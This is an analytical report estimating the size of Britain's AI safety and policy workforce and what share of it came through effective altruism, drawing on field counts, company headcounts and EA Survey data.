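# How much of Britain's AI safety and policy workforce came through effective altruism?

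## What does it mean to have come into AI safety through effective altruism?

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers, and then do it. It began among scholars at Oxford. According to Giving What We Can's *What is effective altruism?*, the name dates from 2012, when team members of Giving What We Can and 80,000 Hours founded the Centre for Effective Altruism and needed a phrase for what they were doing. Giving What We Can asks people to pledge part of their income to charity, and 80,000 Hours gives careers advice. *Effective altruism in depth*, the movement's own introduction, puts EA's following at tens of thousands of people in more than 70 countries. They have paid for malaria nets, campaigned against factory farming and lobbied for better defences against pandemics.

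They also took an early interest in artificial intelligence. Effective altruists usually choose a problem by asking how large it is, how much extra effort would help, and how many people already work on it. They think the risks from AI rank highly on all three counts. In their view, machines may match human abilities within decades, people might then lose control of them or a small group might use them to seize power, and the damage would affect every later generation. The effect on later generations matters especially to longtermists, who hold that improving the far future is a key moral priority. As for neglect, *Effective altruism in depth* compares a few thousand researchers working on AI alignment (the problem of making very capable systems keep serving human values) with hundreds of thousands or more people working to make AI more powerful.

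A person can reject any step of that argument and still work in AI safety. Someone who cares about computer security, or who wants products that work, may apply for the same jobs that longtermists do, so safety workers cannot all be counted as effective altruists.

The movement's best-known route into jobs is 80,000 Hours, which Benjamin Todd and William MacAskill started in 2011 while at Oxford and named after the number of hours in a typical career. It has ranked AI as its top problem since 2016 and moved most of its effort there in early 2025. It publishes guides, podcasts and videos, runs a job board, sends employers lists of candidates, and had given one-to-one advice to more than 7,500 people by early 2026. Its main funder is Coefficient Giving, a foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy. In its current strategy, 80,000 Hours (2026) describes itself as part of the EA "ecosystem"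 but with an audience much wider than the EA community. Someone who uses its website may therefore have no other connection to effective altruism.

### The employers, and the fraction

Four broad kinds of employer in Britain have AI safety and policy jobs. The first is government, where the AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced models for dangerous abilities, and departments and regulators employ officials who work on AI policy. AISI began as the Frontier AI Taskforce and was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. The second is company laboratories with safety and policy teams, most prominently Google DeepMind in London. The third is universities with research centres, including Oxford and Cambridge. The fourth is charities and think tanks, such as the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), along with a few small companies like Apollo Research, which tests models for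 deceptive behaviour. MATS Research, which trains new safety researchers, used a similar list when it interviewed employers about hiring, and also included funders, whose grantmakers help decide which of the others can afford staff.

The share of these people who came through effective altruism is a fraction:

EA share = people in the chosen workforce who count as EA ÷ everyone in the chosen workforce

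The share depends on whether the workforce is defined narrowly, as staff at organisations devoted to AI safety, or broadly, as everyone in Britain whose job is substantially AI safety or AI policy. There is no census of either group. As a hypothetical example, suppose 100 people work at the dedicated organisations and 40 of them count as EA, a share of 40%. If the broad definition adds another 300 people, of whom 15 count as EA, the share drops to 55 out of 400, or about 14%.

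The numerator, the number of people who came through effective altruism (EA), is harder to define. In *The Definition of Effective Altruism*, MacAskill argues that people must agree on what EA is before they can debate it meaningfully. He was writing about academic debate, but a headcount also needs an agreed definition, and the movement's own language offers little help. *Effective altruism in depth* treats anyone who applies EA principles to find better ways of helping others as a participant, so a civil servant could belong to the movement without having heard of it. To count people, a researcher needs a criterion that can be checked against survey answers, CVs or grant records.

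### Four measures

The *self-description measure* counts people only if they call themselves effective altruists. This leaves the decision to them, but it misses the many people with strong ties to the movement who avoid the label. More of them have avoided it since November 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been one of the movement's most prominent donors. A month later Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that runs the annual EA Survey, asked 1,312 people in the community about the collapse. About 38% said they were now less likely to associate themselves with EA publicly, more than the 25% who said the collapse had given them concerns about EA's principles. Most respondents were moderately or highly engaged, so the figures are weak evidence about people at the edge of the community.

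In Britain, reluctance to identify as EA may be older than FTX. One commenter on *EA adjacency as FTX trauma*, a post on the movement's online forum, wrote that many people in the UK who work in EA areas would not call themselves EA, and that this had been true of the commenter before 2020. That is only one person's remark, and other commenters gave different reasons for keeping a distance, namely disappointment with the movement's leaders, a wish to look impartial, and worry about future jobs. Some people still use the label. Nanda, who does safety research at Google DeepMind, made a point of saying in *Neel Nanda's Quick takes* that he still identified as an effective altruist and not as "EA adjacent", the usual phrase for someone with ties who declines the label.

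Rethink Priorities' *Please Take the EA Survey 2024* invited responses from people who broadly identify with EA or who are at all engaged with the community, "however loosely". Some respondents would therefore not meet the self-description measure, so the survey does not provide a ready-made count of people who do.

The *route measure* counts a person if an EA organisation, event or adviser played a material part in their entering the field. This comes closest to what most people mean by "came through", but somebody has to decide what counts as material, and the result depends on the question asked. In 2020 Open Philanthropy asked people who did longtermist work, or were interested in it, to pick the four factors that had most increased their expected positive impact on the world. Of the 867 factors they picked, about 45 to 50% were clearly related to EA or neighbouring communities; the rest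 included things like a supportive family. The foundation ran a similar survey in 2023. Asya reports in *The case for AI safety capacity building work* that, for 60% of respondents, the top four influences included a programme or organisation that her team at the foundation was funding. University groups came up most often (25% of 329 people), then 80,000 Hours (20%).

The two headline figures, about half in 2020 and 60% in 2023, do not show a rise, because the first is a share of factors and the second a share of people. If every respondent named two EA factors and two others, the share of factors would be 50% and the share of people 100%. Neither group was a random sample of a workforce, in Britain or elsewhere. In 2020 the foundation picked respondents for their expected impact, and in 2023 it included early-career people who seemed promising.

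Programmes' own records don't depend on people's memories, but they are incomplete. 80,000 Hours wrote in an August 2026 job advertisement that roughly half the people hired for roles it had run searches for were never in its database. Some of them may have had no link with EA, while others may have read the 80,000 Hours website for years without giving their names.

The *funding measure* counts a person if an EA-aligned funder paid for their training, research or employer. It is useful because grants are documented and the sums are large. Asya's team gave away more than $150 million in 2025, to recipients that included MATS, 80,000 Hours, the training organisation BlueDot Impact and the London Initiative for Safe AI, a research centre. Open Philanthropy's *Funding for work that builds capacity to address risks from transformative AI* lists training and mentorship programmes, events, groups,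 podcasts and videos among the things the funder has paid for. But the measure counts everyone at a think tank that such a funder supports, including an office manager who answered a job advertisement, and misses a committed effective altruist who paid for her own training and works at Google. The term "EA-aligned" also needs defining, since *Effective altruism in depth* describes Coefficient Giving only as a foundation "inspired by effective altruism".

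Last, the *any-tie measure* counts a person with any recorded link to EA, such as a conference talk, a pledge to give or a seat on a board. When 80,000 Hours became independent of its parent charity in 2025, its new board included Konstantin Sietzy, Deputy Director of Talent and Operations at AISI. That seat is enough for the measure to count him, though it isn't evidence of how he came to work on AI. Calling oneself an effective altruist, coming in by an EA route and taking EA money are all ties, so if the records are complete, the any-tie figure is at least as high as each of the other three. More searching can only add links, so two any-tie figures are comparable only if the searches were equally thorough. The measure is useful for finding possible conflicts of interest but is a poor guide to where people came from.

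### One researcher, four answers

Leah is a hypothetical researcher. In the last year of her computer science degree, she read several 80,000 Hours articles about AI risk. She then took a three-month AI safety fellowship funded by Coefficient Giving, and AISI hired her soon afterwards. If anyone asks, she says she is a scientist and not an effective altruist.

| Measure | Does Leah count? | What settles it |
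|---|---|---|
| Self-description | No | She does not use the label |
| Route | Probably | Whether the articles or the fellowship played a material part in her entering the field |
| Funding | Yes | The grant behind the fellowship (taxpayers pay her salary) |
| Any tie | Yes | The fellowship, provided that someone has a record of it |

Small changes to Leah's story would change which measures include her. If she had accepted a doctoral place in AI security before reading anything by 80,000 Hours, and the fellowship had merely filled a summer, she would no longer count under the route measure but still would under the funding measure. If her university had paid for the fellowship, she would no longer count under the funding measure but might well still count under the route measure because of the articles. Even if everyone answered honestly, a team of ten people with exactly Leah's original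 history would have an EA share of 0% by self-description and 100% by funding.

### Contact, cause and belief

People who argue about EA in British AI often conflate three claims: that workers in the field had contact with the movement, that the movement led them into their careers, and that they bring its views to their work. Each claim needs different evidence.

Contact with effective altruism is the easiest link to establish, but it is the weakest evidence that someone came into AI safety through the movement. 80,000 Hours says its website has had more than ten million readers, so someone who has thought seriously about a career in AI safety may well have come across it, whatever they made of it.

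To say that effective altruism caused someone's career, we need to know what the person would have done without its help, which is hard to work out for real careers. According to a summary in Asya's post, the founder of Apollo was given *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's 2014 book on the dangers of advanced AI, in his first week at university in 2015. To prepare for safety work, he studied cognitive science and computer science, took a master's degree in machine learning and began a doctorate. In 2022 he started safety research on the side with a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund, an EA grantmaker. He did MATS in early 2023 and then founded Apollo. Without the grant, he might well have arrived a year or two later, but it is much harder to say what he would have done without the book. One grantmaker whom Asya quotes thinks they would probably have found a way into AI governance anyway,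 and credits a career grant and a GovAI fellowship with speeding things up. If that is right, the programmes helped this person start earlier but did not cause their career.

Helping someone get a job in AI safety is also different from bringing them into the field. In its review of 2023 to mid-2025, 80,000 Hours claimed 15 cases in which its candidate searches had led someone to take a role that otherwise likely wouldn't have been filled. In each case, the employer had not been considering the candidate, and the candidate had not applied by another route. That is a sensible test of whether the search made a difference to the vacancy, but the candidate might already have worked in AI safety for years.

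A tie to EA is weak evidence of what someone believes about AI, because effective altruists disagree among themselves about it. Rethink Priorities' *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* found that highly engaged respondents rated AI risk more highly than less engaged ones, who put more emphasis on climate change, global health and poverty. A slight tie therefore reveals less about someone's views on AI than a strong one does. Many people with no connection to the movement could also fear a catastrophe from AI.

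Sincerely believing in EA doesn't necessarily change a person's work. An engineer who tests whether a model can write malware would run much the same tests under any moral philosophy, though an official who chooses which risks a team will study has more room to follow her own priorities. None of the four measures shows whether EA views shaped a decision. That would require knowing what the person recommended and whether a colleague without EA ties would have recommended something else.

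### Why people want the number

Critics who think EA has too much say over British AI policy, a charge the government disputes, would take a high share as a sign that officials recruit from a narrow circle with one set of priorities. Defenders' reactions would depend on what they are defending. Asya argues for spending more on training programmes because they reliably change what people do with their lives, and a high share supports that argument. But it is unwelcome to someone defending an official against the accusation of belonging to a faction. These interests could bias the evidence, because much of the data on how people entered the field comes from organisations that gain from a high count, while people describing themselves may have something to lose by using the EA label.

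## How many people work on AI safety and AI policy in Britain?

No census counts Britain's AI safety and policy workers, so the total has to be estimated by adding up the staff of each employer. The best starting point is a worldwide tally. In *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, Stephen McAleese (2025) estimated that about 600 full-time equivalents (FTEs) were working on technical AI safety in September 2025, and about 500 on non-technical work such as policy, governance and advocacy. One FTE is one person working full time, or several part-timers whose hours add up to one full-time job. His figures for 2022 were 300 and 100.

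McAleese looked for organisations with web searches and Gemini Deep Research, a Google tool that searches the web and writes reports on what it finds. He then visited the organisations' websites himself and estimated each organisation's headcount from its team page, LinkedIn and published research. Where only some of the staff worked on AI safety, he guessed the fraction. He called each final number "an intuitive guess based on this information".

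A list built this way will contain errors. One reader noticed that Apart Research, which runs research competitions, appeared twice, once with 10 FTEs and once with 40, and McAleese agreed that this was a mistake. But he published the individual entries, so anyone can pick out the British organisations and debate each one separately.

### The British entries

McAleese did not record countries, so the table below picks out the organisations in his post that have their main base in Britain. It uses the version of the post in which the technical list came to 645 FTEs (another version has 629). It omits the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, which he listed as closed in 2024, and international groups that may have some British staff, such as MATS and the campaign group PauseAI (20 FTEs each). The last column shows which organisations exist mainly to work on AI safety, which matters for the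 narrow count later.

| Organisation | What it is | Technical FTEs | Non-technical FTEs | Devoted to AI safety? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Government institute | 50 | 25 | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | Company laboratory | 30 | 10 | No |
| GovAI | Research and training charity | – | 40 | Yes |
| Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence | University centre, Cambridge | – | 25 | No |
| Apollo Research | Model-testing company | 19 | – | Yes |
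| David Krueger's group | University group, Cambridge | 15 | – | No (part of a university) |
| Ada Lovelace Institute | Think tank on data and AI | – | 15 | No |
| Conjecture | Research company | 10 | – | Yes |
| London Initiative for Safe AI | Research centre | 10 | – | Yes |
| ControlAI | Campaign group | – | 10 | Yes |
| Forethought | Research group | – | 8 | Yes |
| Center on Long-Term Risk | Research charity | – | 5 | Yes |
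| Centre for Long-Term Resilience | Think tank on extreme risks | – | 5 | No |
| Geodesic | Research group | 4 | – | Yes |
| Centre for the Study of Existential Risk | University centre, Cambridge | – | 3 | No |
| Aligned AI | Research company | 2 | – | Yes |
| Formation Research | Research group | 2 | – | Yes |
| ARIA | Government research funder | 1 | – | No |
| Total | | 143 | 146 | |

That makes 289 FTEs, about a quarter of the worldwide total. More than half (155) are at AISI, Google DeepMind and GovAI, so miscounting the staff at any one of the three could affect the total more than leaving out several small charities.

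### What had changed by late 2026

In a 2026 job advertisement, Apollo Research described itself as a team of about 35 in London and Europe, nearly double the 19 on McAleese's list. Some of the 35 presumably live outside Britain, and not all of them do research. In January, Apollo Research (2026) announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated public purpose as well as shareholders. At the time, it was also setting up a product team to build tools for monitoring AI agents. It has since opened an office in San Francisco, and in *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) it announced another for Washington. As Apollo opens offices abroad, its total headcount becomes a worse guide to how many people it employs in Britain.

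Conjecture may have shrunk. Its founder, Connor Leahy, ran the company until 2026 and is now US Director of ControlAI, according to his Wikipedia article. It is unclear whether Conjecture still employs ten safety researchers, so the totals below exclude it. Krueger had already left Cambridge for the University of Montreal when McAleese made his list, though some of Krueger's former group may have stayed at Cambridge.

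The counts here leave out GovAI's fellows. They do real research, but they are closer to trainees than to staff, and many soon join another employer. In 2025 GovAI took a record 74 people through a full-time, three-month fellowship, with groups in Washington and London. That equals 18.5 FTEs over the year, almost half of McAleese's figure for the whole organisation. Including the fellows would tend to raise the EA share under the route and funding measures, because EA-aligned funders pay for many programmes of this kind.

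AISI has grown as well, which makes its 75 a floor.

Another option is to update the whole list at once using the trends McAleese fitted to his data, which give annual growth of 21% in technical FTEs and roughly 30% in non-technical ones. At those rates, Britain's 143 technical and 146 non-technical FTEs would have become about 173 and 190 by September 2026, for a total of 363. The trends are less reliable than they look, though, because McAleese gave every organisation its present size from the year it was founded. DeepMind, for example, appears with 30 safety researchers in 2010. One reader who had been around the field in 2015 thought that at most 30 people in the world were doing safety research then, while McAleese's curve showed about 50. McAleese accepted that his figure was too high. Overstating past numbers makes growth look slower than it was, and the method misses all hiring by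 existing organisations, including Apollo's.

### The objections under the post

The most important criticism came from a researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, who said McAleese had counted people at AI safety organisations and not people working on AI safety. Some staff at those organisations do other things, which inflates the figure. But the researcher expected the count to miss far more people than it wrongly included, especially in universities, where someone can spend nearly all their time on safety without using the term or belonging to a group that does. A smaller problem was undercounting within the listed organisations, such as the researcher's own centre, which McAleese put at 10 FTEs and the researcher put at 18.

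McAleese agreed. He replied that he was using staff at safety organisations as a proxy for the size of the field, and that someone who divided their time between ordinary language-model research and alignment would not be counted. He said he might add an "other" category.

A researcher at Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre, by contrast, thought McAleese's count was too high. The researcher wrote that the centre's 25 FTEs covered a very broad range of work on AI governance, ethics and the humanities, and that perhaps a quarter of it was relevant to governing transformative AI, meaning systems powerful enough to change society on a large scale. That would be about six people. The researcher expected the same to be true of other broad organisations, such as the Ada Lovelace Institute. McAleese conceded that he might have overestimated in some cases and offered to lower the Leverhulme figure.

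Whether to lower the figure depends on whom it is meant to count. The six belong in a count of people worried about very powerful systems, and most of the 25 belong in a count of everyone in AI policy. Someone who studies the ethics of facial recognition, for example, works on AI policy but not on transformative AI, and a minister choosing advisers on AI might well consult her.

Another reader estimated the undercount from McAleese's own revisions. In 2022 McAleese estimated that there had been fewer than 50 technical safety researchers in 2016, but by 2025 he had raised that figure to more than 100. The reader reasoned that if McAleese kept discovering people who had been in the field for years, the true total was probably still 50 to 100% higher than his count. McAleese replied that he had added organisations, which fits the reader's account, but that he had also changed the model. In the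 old model, organisations started with one person and grew steadily, while in the new one they have their full size from the start. Part of the upward revision therefore came from the change of model rather than from newly discovered people, so doubling his count looks like too large a correction.

Applying the specific corrections to the 289 gives:

289 − 19 (Leverhulme) − 15 (Krueger) − 10 (Conjecture) + 16 (Apollo) = 261

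The total barely changes because the errors happen to offset each other. This is somewhat reassuring about the organisations McAleese found, but it isn't evidence about the people he never looked for.

### Safety staff at the London AI companies

The largest group of such people may be at the companies that build advanced AI. McAleese counted only teams he believed worked full time on technical safety or interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model). He estimated that Anthropic had 40 full-time-equivalent technical staff worldwide and OpenAI had 15, and several readers thought his numbers for the big laboratories were low.

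Google DeepMind is the biggest of these employers in Britain, with around 2,000 staff according to City AM's *OpenAI backs London with hub expansion and new roles*. British companies normally report their headcount in their annual accounts, but DeepMind's don't provide a useful figure. Its *Directors' Report and Financial Statements* for 2024 explains that other parts of Alphabet, Google's parent, directly employ its workforce.

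In 2024, a member of Google DeepMind's AGI alignment and frontier safety teams said they had about 30 to 50 people, depending on where one drew the boundary. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people across most intellectual work.) That excluded colleagues who worked on present-day safety or on making models robust against attack. The teams had grown by 39% in the previous year and by another 37% so far in 2024. Two more years of 37% growth would have brought them to between 56 and 94 people, but no published figure confirms this. The team wanted to grow, and in *AGI Safety and Alignment Google DeepMind is hiring* it called people its biggest bottleneck by far. Some members may work outside Britain. With policy staff added, a reasonable range for London is 40 to 100.

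TahawulTech's *Anthropic AI plans UK expansion* reported, from a LinkedIn post by the company's regional head Pip White, that Anthropic had more than 200 employees in London, including around 60 "AI safety researchers". IT Channel Oxygen's *All aboard Claude* (2026) also gave more than 200 employees, but called the 60 "AI researchers". City AM's *UK chief executives scramble as Anthropic expands London AI hub* gives the same total without a breakdown. If all 60 do safety research, the London office alone has 50% more safety researchers than McAleese estimated for the whole company. His estimate may well have been too low, but a journalist could also have added or dropped the word "safety". This report uses a range of 20 to 60 for Anthropic.

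OpenAI has a smaller research staff. Tech.eu's *OpenAI to move to first permanent London office* (2026) put its London staff at around 200 in April 2026, of whom around 30 were researchers. The rest work in engineering, sales, customer support, policy and other jobs, and RTÉ's *OpenAI to open first permanent London office in 2027* gives a similar list. OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, told City AM that the London staff would take charge of parts of its research, including work on developing models safely, but didn't say how many would work on safety. OpenAI probably has between 5 and 20 safety and policy staff in London.

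Together the three companies account for between 65 and 180 people, with 110 as a middle guess. As a rough check, Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, suggested that everyone focused on making AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight. If that means about 350 people, the capacity of a large airliner, the middle guess would put about a third of them in London, which is believable because DeepMind is there. The upper estimate would put about half of them there, which looks high.

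The estimate depends heavily on what counts as safety work. The three companies together employ about 2,400 people in Britain, most of whom do research, engineering or sales with no special connection to safety. If the estimate included all of them, they would far outnumber the safety workers at any other employer.

### Universities, think tanks and government departments

There are no headcounts for the remaining groups, so the figures below are assumptions, which readers can replace with their own.

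Krueger's entry suggests that one university safety group might have around 15 people, counting doctoral students. If Britain has between 5 and 15 groups of that size, or an equivalent number of people working outside such groups, universities contribute 75 to 225 people. This estimate includes the Leverhulme Centre and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk.

Think tank staff are harder to count because few of them work only on AI. McAleese's figures for the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience add up to 20 people. General policy institutes, trade bodies, and defence and security research groups also publish on AI. The allowance for all these organisations together is 50 to 150 people.

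Officials outside AISI are probably the largest group, and their number is the most uncertain. AI policy is spread across the technology department, the Cabinet Office, defence, health, and regulators for data, competition, communications and finance. If 12 such bodies have AI teams of 12 to 40 people each, there are 144 to 480 officials in total. The range is wide mostly because it is unclear what counts as an AI policy job. Many civil servants spend a day a week on AI, and a small change in the definition would include or exclude them.

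### A narrow figure and a broad one

The narrow count covers paid staff, in any role, at British organisations devoted to AI safety. It includes an operations manager at Apollo but not an alignment researcher at DeepMind. The eleven organisations marked "yes" in the table have 185 of the 289 FTEs. Updating Apollo and dropping Conjecture raises the 185 to 191. If AISI has doubled since McAleese's estimate, and if he missed about 35 people at small organisations, the total is about 300. The unadjusted list gives a low estimate of around 200. Doubling the 185, on the most pessimistic reading of the post, gives 370, so 400 is a sensible ceiling. The range is wide mainly because AISI's headcount is uncertain, and a firm figure would narrow it considerably.

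The narrow count excludes 80,000 Hours and other bodies whose main business is careers advice or movement-building. Given its focus on AI, 80,000 Hours could be counted as an AI safety organisation, but including its staff would raise the EA share without adding any information about who other organisations hire.

The broad count adds everyone else in Britain who spends at least half of their paid time on AI safety or AI policy. It includes doctoral students but excludes people on short fellowships, engineers who make chatbots faster, and civil servants who only use them.

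| Group | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisations devoted to AI safety (the narrow count) | 200 | 300 | 400 |
| Safety and policy staff at the three AI companies | 65 | 110 | 180 |
| Universities | 75 | 150 | 225 |
| General think tanks | 50 | 100 | 150 |
| Officials outside AISI | 144 | 300 | 480 |
| Broad count | 534 | 960 | 1,435 |

The errors in these estimates probably aren't independent, because a stricter reading of "at least half of their paid time" would lower the counts for universities, think tanks and departments together. If they were independent, some estimates would be too high and others too low, so adding up all the low figures, or all the high ones, would exaggerate the uncertainty. The table also mixes FTEs with numbers of people. Three lecturers who each spend a third of their week on safety make one FTE, but none of them would be included in the broad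 count.

Suppose, for illustration, that 120 people in the dedicated organisations count as EA by some measure, and that nobody else in Britain does.

| Workforce | Size | EA share |
|---|---|---|
| Dedicated organisations, straight from McAleese's list | 185 | 65% |
| All the British entries on his list | 289 | 42% |
| Narrow count, middle figure | 300 | 40% |
| Broad count, low figure | 534 | 22% |
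| Broad count, middle figure | 960 | 13% |
| Broad count, high figure | 1,435 | 8% |

The same 120 people from effective altruism could be two-thirds of the workforce in a critic's report and one-twelfth in an official's, depending on how many other people each counts.

Some of the people outside the dedicated organisations would count too. If 5% of the other 660 in the middle estimate did, 153 people would count in all and the broad share would be 16%. For the share to stay at 40%, 264 of the 660 would have to count, which would mean that effective altruists were as common in Whitehall departments and university laboratories as in the dedicated organisations.

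## What do surveys of effective altruists show about the British workforce?

The EA Survey, which began in 2014, is the largest source of data on what effective altruists do for a living. Rethink Priorities ran the latest full edition at the end of 2024 and analysed answers from 2,078 people. Respondents reported how they had found the movement, what work they did, how they hoped to do good and which causes they thought deserved the most resources.

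Respondents chose whether to take part. About 29% reached the survey through an email sent directly to them, 18.5% through 80,000 Hours and 15% through Astral Codex Ten, a blog with many readers in the movement. This kind of recruitment works well for reaching people who still follow EA newsletters and blogs. It would probably miss a safety researcher who joined a university EA group in 2016, took a job at Google DeepMind and hasn't opened a newsletter since, although the route measure might well count her.

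### The British respondents

About 13.5% of respondents, or roughly 280 people, lived in the UK. Only the United States had more, with 34%. London had more respondents than any other city, about 140, or half the UK total. A third of respondents in the UK had come from another country, compared with an eighth of those in the United States, so some UK respondents may have joined the movement elsewhere and moved to Britain for work.

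The British respondents stand out most for how involved they are in EA. Respondents place themselves on a five-point scale, which Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2019* sets out in full. People in the third category have read or listened to several things about EA and sometimes consider its principles when choosing a job or charity. Those in the fourth might have attended a large EA conference or applied for careers coaching. Those in the fifth are heavily involved, perhaps because they help run an EA group or work at an EA-aligned organisation.

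In 2024, 41% of British respondents chose the fifth category, compared with 24% of Americans. The figure was 49% in London and 72% in Oxford, but Britain would still have been ahead of the United States without Oxford. Part of the gap may reflect where EA organisations have their offices, since a job at one of them is among the scale's examples of high engagement. Britain was also ahead in *EA Survey 2022*, in which Elsey and Moss reported that 65% of British respondents were in the top two categories, compared with 56% of Americans. British respondents made up 14% of that survey's sample.

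British respondents also rated AI risk higher than American ones did. Rethink Priorities compared the combined ratings for AI, biosecurity, nuclear security and existential risk with those for global health and mental health. British respondents leaned further towards the first group than Americans did, by about 0.18 points. This difference was small, since individual scores within each country typically varied by about a point.

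The published answers about careers cover the whole sample, not just Britain. When Rethink Priorities asked about people's main strategy for having an impact through their careers, 18.5% chose research, 15% chose earning to give (taking a well-paid job in order to donate) and 14% were still deciding. When asked separately about their main approach to doing good, 28.7% said they worked full time on a cause they considered impactful, 26.5% chose effective giving and 26% were building skills for later. Neither question mentions AI, so the answers could refer to work on other causes, such as malaria vaccines or chicken welfare.

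The 2024 survey appears to be the latest with published results. Rethink Priorities planned a smaller survey for 2025 and another full one for 2026, but it still presents the 2024 findings as recent in its digest of the cause ratings, which came from about 1,850 people.

### From EAs who work on AI to AI workers who are EAs

The survey can show what fraction of effective altruists work on AI, but the EA share is the fraction of AI workers who are effective altruists. Similarly, if a survey of British chess clubs found that a tenth of the players were accountants, that alone would not show what fraction of accountants play chess, which also depends on how many players and accountants there are.

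The survey is still useful for estimating the numerator, the number of effective altruists with AI safety or policy jobs in Britain:

British EAs in AI work = British respondents × share of them working on AI ÷ fraction of the community that answered

The last term is the survey's coverage. If 15% of the 280 British respondents worked on AI, that would be 42 people. They would represent 84 people if coverage were 50%, and 168 if it were 25%. The 15% and both coverage figures are assumptions, but other survey results can improve on them.

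A Rethink Priorities researcher has released a breakdown of the 2024 survey answers by cause. About 630 respondents worked for an EA organisation or did direct work on a cause, and 266 of them (42%) said their work involved AI risk. Those 266 people made up 12.8% of the full sample of 2,078.

The British figure is probably higher than 12.8%, because highly engaged people are more likely to work on a cause full time. Weighting the regional results by their size puts about 28% of the whole sample in the fifth category, compared with 41% in Britain. If everyone who worked on AI were in that category, and people in it were equally likely to work on AI in every country, the British share would be 12.8% × 41 ÷ 28, or about 19%. Some AI workers must be in the lower categories, so the correction should be smaller. The British share would exceed 19% only if highly engaged people in Britain were also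 more likely than those elsewhere to choose AI, which is possible because AISI and DeepMind attract people to the field. A range of 13% to 19% seems reasonable, and it includes the assumed 15%.

80,000 Hours' *How are resources in effective altruism allocated across issues?* (2021) estimated that about 430 highly engaged effective altruists worldwide were working on AI in 2019. AI made up 18% of the causes that the most engaged respondents said they were working on, and the article multiplied that share by a little under 2,400 people. 80,000 Hours later issued a correction saying that roughly 2,300 people were in the top two engagement categories combined, not in the top one alone. Respondents in both categories gave similar answers, so the 430 may still hold as an estimate for the two combined.

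But McAleese counted only about 400 FTEs in the field worldwide in 2022, and effective altruists alone probably didn't exceed that number three years earlier. His count was incomplete, but the survey question was also broad, covering people who were studying or researching a cause as well as those with jobs in it. Respondents could also name several causes, and the 18% for AI was a share of answers, not of people. The 2024 breakdown is a better guide because it covers only people who said they worked for an EA organisation or did direct work.

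### How much of the community answers?

Nobody knows what share of effective altruists the survey reached, because nobody has a list of them to compare it with. The 2024 survey team acknowledged that the community's true composition is unknown and suspected that less engaged people were less likely to respond.

In 2019 Rethink Priorities tried to estimate what share of effective altruists took the survey by comparing responses with the rough sizes of three groups. The movement's online forum had 1,522 active accounts, and 613 respondents said they were members. Organisers of local groups reported 2,124 regular attendees, and 907 respondents said they belonged to a group. In a Slack workspace shared by the Centre for Effective Altruism, 80,000 Hours and the Global Priorities Institute, a research centre in Oxford, 11 of 28 people polled had taken the survey. All three comparisons suggest a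 response rate of about 40%.

The survey had 926 respondents in the top two engagement categories, so 40% coverage implied about 2,315 such people worldwide. Rethink Priorities could only guess at the survey's coverage of the third category. The three categories together would contain about 4,800 people if the survey had reached 30% of that group, or 9,600 if it had reached 10%. Rethink Priorities' central estimate of the total was 6,500, and it gave a 90% chance that the true figure was between 4,700 and 10,000.

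The 40% response rate may not hold for British AI workers, because all three comparisons involve people who spend time in EA forums, groups and offices. Local groups are a particularly poor guide to Britain, where only 26% of respondents belonged to one in 2024. Giving What We Can provides a lower figure. It had 4,400 members at around the time of the 2018 survey, and only 843 of them, or 19%, took it. Rethink Priorities set this figure aside because many people who take the pledge have little to do with the community. That may be right for estimating the community's size, but many AI safety workers with EA ties may be just as detached from it.

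Senior people might also skip the survey for fear that their answers would identify them. Rethink Priorities had heard that some prominent figures in the movement feared this. It thought the published data carried no such risk, but a civil servant whose department disputes EA's influence could easily have the same fear.

The community has also changed size since 2019. *Is effective altruism growing?* estimated that it had about 7,400 active members in 2021, 2,600 of them "committed", and was growing by 10 to 20% a year. FTX collapsed in late 2022. The number of survey respondents fell by about 40% between the 2022 and 2024 surveys.

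A smaller community would explain some of that fall, but probably not most of it. The Centre for Effective Altruism runs conferences and online courses and supports local groups. In *Building sustainable momentum*, its chief executive, Zach, and chief of staff, Oscar, describe "moderate decreases" in engagement with these programmes during 2023 and 2024, and a 40% drop would be more than moderate. Casual followers losing interest doesn't explain the fall either, because about 56% of respondents were in the top two engagement categories in 2022 and about 55% in 2024. The number of highly engaged respondents must therefore also have fallen by around 40%. Presumably, many people who were still involved didn't fill in the survey.

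There are two rough ways to estimate the survey's coverage in 2024. One is to compare the number of highly engaged respondents with the size of the committed community. If 55% of the sample was in the top two engagement categories, that is about 1,150 people. Coverage would then be 44% if the committed community was still the size it was in 2021, 2,600 people, and 37% if it had grown by 20%. This assumes that "committed" means much the same as the top two categories.

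The other method is to count how many respondents came back. Rethink Priorities can track people who log in or give the same email address each time. Of the roughly 3,200 people it could track from the 2022 survey, about 730 (23%) reappeared in 2024. If those 3,200 had been typical of the community and had all stayed in it, coverage in 2024 would have been about 23%, or slightly more after allowing for people who took part without identifying themselves. Some had surely left the movement or changed their email address, so the survey reached a larger fraction of those who remained. But people who have filled in one survey are more likely than others to fill in the next, so the return rate would overstate coverage of people who didn't take part in 2022.

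If coverage were 25%, the 266 respondents whose work involved AI risk would represent about 1,060 people worldwide, almost as many as the 1,100 FTEs McAleese counted in the whole field in 2025. That could be true only if many of those people worked on AI for part of the week or at places missing from his list. A range of 25% to 50% still looks fair, with 35% as a middle guess.

### The numerator

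The table applies the formula to the 280 British respondents and rounds the results to the nearest five people.

| Share working on AI | 25% coverage | 35% coverage | 50% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13% (same as the whole sample) | 145 | 105 | 75 |
| 15% (small allowance for higher British engagement) | 170 | 120 | 85 |
| 19% (largest allowance) | 215 | 150 | 105 |

So around 120 effective altruists were working on AI risk in Britain in late 2024, with a plausible range of 75 to 215. The estimate depends on very few people, because a share of 15% means only 42 respondents. If ten more staff at GovAI or AISI had taken the survey, the estimate would have risen by nearly a quarter. Rethink Priorities warns that a keen local organiser can noticeably change a city's numbers, and half the British sample lives in London.

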